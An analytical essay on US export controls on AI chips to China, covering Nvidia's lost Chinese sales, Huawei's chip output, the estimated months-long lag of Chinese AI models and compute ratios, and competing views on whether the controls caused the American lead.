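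By 2012 the American share of the satellite market had fallen below half, and European manufacturers were selling satellites without American parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. The government took more than a decade to respond. In a law signed in January 2013, Congress let the President relax the rules, but not for China.

It is less certain how much of the decline the rules caused. Telecommunications companies ordered fewer satellites after the investment boom of the late 1990s collapsed, and European firms had government support. No comparison group of satellite makers faced the same market without the rules, and a falling market share doesn't show what happened to research.

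Satellite buyers also had good alternatives, because European firms could build comparable satellites and had room to take more orders. Buyers of chipmaking equipment have similar alternatives, except for the few machines that only one company makes. But the foreign factories able to make the best AI chips depend on American technology and have to obey American rules. A Chinese buyer who cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chip therefore has no equal one to buy elsewhere, and can only smuggle or rent Nvidia's.

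### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Nvidia has lost nearly all of its direct business in China. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and that October he said it had fallen to zero. He did not explain how he measured it. Sales recovered a little when Washington licensed the H200, to perhaps 80,000 to 96,000 chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production averages about 220,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. Counting only those two companies, Nvidia's share was 27 to 30 per cent, and it returned to zero when the company stopped shipping in November.

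That figure covers only chips that Chinese companies buy openly and install at home. By ChinaTalk's count in April 2026, about two thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies came from foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's, including chips they rented abroad or bought from smugglers. Nvidia still earned revenue from its chips that reached Chinese companies this way, so its market share in China makes its lost revenue look larger than it was. Sales to meet the Chinese demand that moved to Malaysia and Japan continued to fund its research.

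The November 2026 rule on rented computing threatens this indirect business. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia posts 14th straight record quarter a week after Huang's exit* reports data centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the last quarter. At that rate, the loss would be 10 to 14 per cent of annual data centre revenue.

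### Lost sales when chips are scarce

A lost sale reduces a company's income only if nobody else wants the product. Suppose Nvidia can get enough factory capacity and memory for 100 chips, and has orders for 80 from American customers and 50 from Chinese ones. If the US government bans all sales to China, Nvidia sells 80 chips instead of 100, and its income falls. If American customers order 120, Nvidia sells 100 with or without the ban, so the ban changes who gets the chips but doesn't affect research spending.

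Nvidia says it is now in the second situation. Colette Kress, who has run the company since Huang resigned on 12 November, told investors that the rule on rented computing would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders for Nvidia's newest chips. She has an interest in reassuring shareholders, but the company's figures support her. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that revenue grew from $96.2 billion to $115.8 billion in one quarter, an increase about eight times as large as that quarter's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China. Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter while assuming no data centre computing revenue from China. The condition that H200 exports must not use factory capacity needed by American customers also suggests that capacity is scarce.

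The claim that lost Chinese sales are cutting research does not currently hold for Nvidia. It was closer to the truth in 2025, when the US government suddenly required a licence for the H20. Nvidia had built those chips for China and could not easily sell them elsewhere, so it took a $4.5 billion charge. Designing a chip to fit under a threshold therefore makes a company more exposed to the next rule change, which can leave it with stock made for a single market.

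Other firms have less protection. A maker of older chips or standard tools may have no queue of customers, and the suppliers in the New York Fed study clearly had none. Service companies can lose money even when demand is strong, because they cannot store an unsold day of access. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's leading models. Lawfare notes that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so the company had to shut the models off worldwide until the government withdrew the controls less than three weeks later. Lawfare calls such losses an "export-control tax", and in this case the company lost sales everywhere.

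Nvidia is also protected only while the shortage lasts. Once factories can make as many AI chips as customers outside China want, each refused sale will reduce its revenue, much as ITIF assumes. If Nvidia then lost the $44 billion to $62 billion that Jefferies forecast, and still spent a tenth of its revenue on research as it did in the year to January 2025, its research spending would be $4.4 billion to $6.2 billion a year lower.

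## Whether the lead has held

In December 2026 the United States leads China in model capability, total compute, the quality of its best chips and chip output. The lead is about half a year in models and roughly 50 to 1 in production of new computing power. The dispute is about how much of the lead the export controls caused.

### Model capability

Evaluators usually express this lead as a time lag calculated from test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Using it, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

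Some of that variation comes from the timing of releases. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had scored 146.8, so the lag was a little over three months, or seven if counted from OpenAI's announcement of o3 the previous December. From September to early December, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek each released a new model, all scoring between 144.6 and 145.3. Meanwhile Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the American best to 154.0. By early December the lag, counted from o3's release, had grown to about seven and a half months.

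The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, scores models with a method used for school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. On the scale CAISI publishes, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May, CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 800, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves nine times in ten, V4 would succeed about four times in ten. V4 was roughly level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

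By DeepSeek's own results, V4 is only about two months behind. DeepSeek chose which tests to publish, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two tests whose questions are not public. In one of these, PortBench, models rewrite programs in another programming language. V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a well-known mathematics contest the scores were 97 and 100, so a comparison based on older tests will make the two models look nearly equal. CAISI's method seems the better guide, though CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result.

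Percentage gaps between scores are also misleading. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. On Epoch's index, a gap of only 5.6 per cent in December 2025 corresponded to a lag of seven and a half months.

The lead looked smallest in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But Moonshot's own figures showed K3 beating GPT-5.6 Sol on only 19 of 35 tests and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's count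 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

The parity did not last. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). British and American testers found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By late November the best Chinese model on the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models, so the 18-point gap overstates how much the lead grew.

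Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch comparison of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 and suggests that the lag could now reach nine months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that this earlier Zhipu model, from June, is similar overall to a model OpenAI released in December 2025. The best open models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the British institute's range for open models.

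| Estimate | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | best Chinese and best American models | 7 on average |
| British institute, start of 2025 | open models and the frontier | 6–10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| British institute, 2026 | open models and the frontier | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6, or 4 in cyber |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 |
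| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | a projection | up to 9 |

The lag has stayed near half a year for three years. It probably narrowed a little up to the summer of 2026 and has probably widened since. These figures cover only models that companies have released or shown to evaluators, so they leave out any that American laboratories are still using only internally.

### Total compute

Estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese AI compute range from about 7:1 to 16:1, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. This counts chips by location, so it leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. If rented chips are a fifth of the compute available to these companies, as ChinaTalk estimated, their share rises to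 12.5 per cent and the ratio falls to a little under 6:1.

Counting by owner gives a larger lead. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a falling share, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Five American companies owned 71 per cent, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that this count excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch thinks may be a third of all China's compute. Including them would raise the Chinese share to about 7.5 per cent and cut the ratio to between 9 and 10 to 1.

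80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) gives the highest figure, 16 to 1, for computing power in general. Heffernan reported the same ratio for training compute, a narrower claim.

Harithas argued that the size of the largest clusters matters more than national totals. The gap is wide by that measure. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

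### Best chip and total output

McGuire's comparison, published in December 2025, found that Nvidia's best chip had about five times the TPP of Huawei's. He expected the gap to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027. The fivefold figure uses the 4-bit score of Nvidia's B300. At 8 bits, the B300 has about three times the TPP of Huawei's 910C. In September 2026, Epoch AI forecast a gap of 17.5 times by 2027 and expected Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Both forecasts rely on the same published road maps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sources.

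McGuire's main point was about quantity. He multiplied the expected number of chips from each company by their performance. One of his two scenarios used assumptions generous to Huawei.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, middle scenario | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's chips, high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high scenario | 5% | 4% | 2% |

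In McGuire's middle scenario, the share starts below 3 per cent and falls to 1 per cent in 2027. Later data put Huawei above that scenario, but his conclusion still holds. Epoch now expects 1.5 million Huawei chips this year, halfway between his two figures, and a share of less than 4 per cent, falling to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. McGuire stressed chip factories as the limit, whereas Epoch thinks high-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit.

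80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, counting all companies. The American total consists mostly of chips that TSMC manufactures in Taiwan, so the lead would shrink drastically if Taiwan's factories stopped. The gap in installed computing power is far smaller because many of the chips that Chinese companies use are American.

### Why a lead does not show that controls worked

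China was already behind in both AI models and chips before the first chip rule in October 2022. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no Chinese company had a comparable model. The rule had hardly begun to matter by then, because Chinese laboratories still had the chips they had bought before it and could buy H800s until October 2023.

Some of the effects also arrived late, because until this year Huawei could still build AI chips with diverted TSMC dies and stockpiled memory. The lag of 2023 to 2025 therefore reflects mild controls, and its narrowing in early 2026 is not good evidence that stricter controls fail. The rules on the H20, the H200 and rented computing also kept changing, so no policy has been in force long enough to measure its effect.

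American companies also spent and earned far more, which would put them ahead even without export controls. McGuire put the capital spending of American cloud companies at seven times that of their Chinese competitors, rising to nine times by 2027. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

McGuire replies that the Chinese companies spend little because they cannot buy the chips. The licence applications support him. Exporters applied to ship 3.4 million H200-class chips to China in half a year, which would be worth $85 billion to $102 billion at $25,000 to $30,000 each. The applications were probably inflated, but companies without money don't generate demand on that scale. So the controls explain some of the difference in spending. The difference in revenue is harder to explain by the controls, because most Chinese companies give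 their best models away.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chinese developers describe a shortage of compute. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly said that compute is its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model. These statements are useful because a Chinese company has little reason to make American policy look effective. But they establish only that DeepSeek would use more chips if it had them. Amazon, whose purchases nobody restricts, also says it can't meet its customers' demand for computing this year or next.

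The following estimates of the effect's size come from a rough model that applies the Institute for Progress's rate of three and a quarter months of lag for each doubling of the compute ratio to its October 2026 estimate of China's compute.

| Case | China's compute, millions of H100-equivalents | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 estimate | 4.6 | none |
| Without the 1 million rented abroad | 3.6 | 1.1 months longer |
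| With all 879,000 approved chips delivered | 5.5 | 0.8 months shorter |
| With three million H200s, McGuire's case | 7.6 | 2.4 months shorter |
| With 20–25% of the world's AI compute since 2022, instead of 10% | 9.2–11.5 | 3.3–4.3 months shorter |

The last row comes closest to a world without controls. It uses China's pre-2022 share of Nvidia's revenue, 20 to 25 per cent, which is probably too high for later years because American demand grew so fast. But chips were scarce, so sales to China would have reduced the American total, which would shorten the lag by as much as another month. Unrestricted sales might therefore have cut roughly three to five months from China's lag of six to eight months. If so, the controls account for about half of the present American lead in models, and the United States would still be ahead without them.

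I would not lean hard on these numbers.

The rate assumes that compute converts smoothly into time, and a national total is a poor guide to any one laboratory's position because Chinese companies compete for the same chips. ChinaTalk estimated that remote access is worth about six months of lead, five times the figure in the table, partly because rented chips make up a larger share of the big clusters suited to frontier training.

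The loosening of early 2026 was a poor test of the controls' effect on the lead. Washington began case-by-case review of H200 licences in January, but the first deliveries reached China in August, a month after Kimi K3 came out. At the institute's rate, the autumn's licensed sales of 80,000 to 96,000 chips would shorten the lag by about three days. The episode did test Nvidia's argument that American sales hold Huawei back. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion this year, up from $7.5 billion. Huawei grew while Washington was offering licences and Beijing was turning the chips away, so American refusals can't be the only cause of its growth.

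The November tightening should be more informative, but it is recent and coincided with a crackdown on distillation. According to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can explain a further slip into 2027 but not the original delay. Another source estimated that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027 if the company loses its overseas computing, and said that capacity inside China could not fill the gap.

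Both companies are already adjusting. Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which uses an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times the size. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, where the rule also applies above its limit, and has begun to distil models from Google and Meta. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Lin that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

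### Three positions on the controls

Those who think the controls are the main reason for the gap argue by ruling out other causes. McGuire writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves compute as the explanation. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, makes the same argument and adds that those laboratories stay close by exploiting loopholes and distilling American models. On this view, the lag is only six months because of these workarounds, and stricter enforcement would widen it.

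This argument rules out other explanations for the lag too quickly. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries, that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Some of that follows from the chip shortage, because researchers want to work where they can run experiments, but not all of it. Blablová and Rahman also blame the buggy and poorly documented software for Chinese chips, which would slow developers even if the chips were plentiful. Moreover, if a wide lag counts as success and a narrow one as leakage, no lag could count against the controls. To be testable, the argument needs a prediction, and the delays forecast for 2027 provide one.

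Others accept that the controls gave the United States more time but think they also strengthened China's rival industry. Chan expects the gap in models to widen in the near term while China's industry becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. DeepSeek and Zhipu are working with Huawei to adapt their software to its chips, and every program they move makes it easier for the next company to leave Nvidia. Chan proposes testing China's progress by the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips. The main example so far is Meituan's, but the only evidence for it is the company's own account. Epoch forecasts that Huawei's share of output will shrink until 2028, which suggests that the controls have not yet produced a stronger rival. China would probably have built much of this industry without the controls, since Beijing rationed the H200 when it was on offer.

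Others think being first matters less than using AI widely. Chan told Congress in April that Beijing's goal is to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, not to build artificial general intelligence. A six-month-old model is good enough for most of that. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open models in wide use across the American economy, partly because they are cheap and easy to customise. Chip controls do not prevent this use, because an American company can run a Chinese model on American chips.

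But wide use takes compute too, as Heim argued. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Qian thinks many accounts of Chinese success in using AI present official ambitions as results. The controls may therefore slow adoption inside China even though they can't stop Chinese models from spreading abroad.

### How much depends on the date

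These positions conflict less than they seem, because they concern different leads and different years. Suppose that decisive AI, meaning AI strong enough to give whoever has it first a lasting advantage, arrives by 2028. Then the lag in models and the size of the largest clusters matter most, and a lead of even a few months matters a great deal. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". A Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s would come too late to matter. In this case, the important controls are those on chips and rented computing, since withholding a machine from a Chinese factory today mostly affects chips it would have made years from now.

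If decisive AI arrives in the mid-2030s, the lead in chip output matters more than a lag of some months in 2026. The United States would need China to keep failing at EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory for another decade, and any extra Chinese effort that the controls provoked would have had time to produce results. This scenario weakens the case for controls on chips more than the case for controls on chipmaking tools, because tools are harder to copy. If AI instead works more like electricity, with no single decisive moment, the countries that use it best gain most, and a lead in frontier models is one advantage among several.

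Amodei wants a large lead for another reason. He argues that American companies could slow down for safety's sake only by as much as their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Amodei's limit may also be too strict. Chinese laboratories distil American models and train on American chips, so if American companies released stronger models more slowly, the Chinese would have less to copy, and a six-month pause would probably shorten the lead by less than six months.
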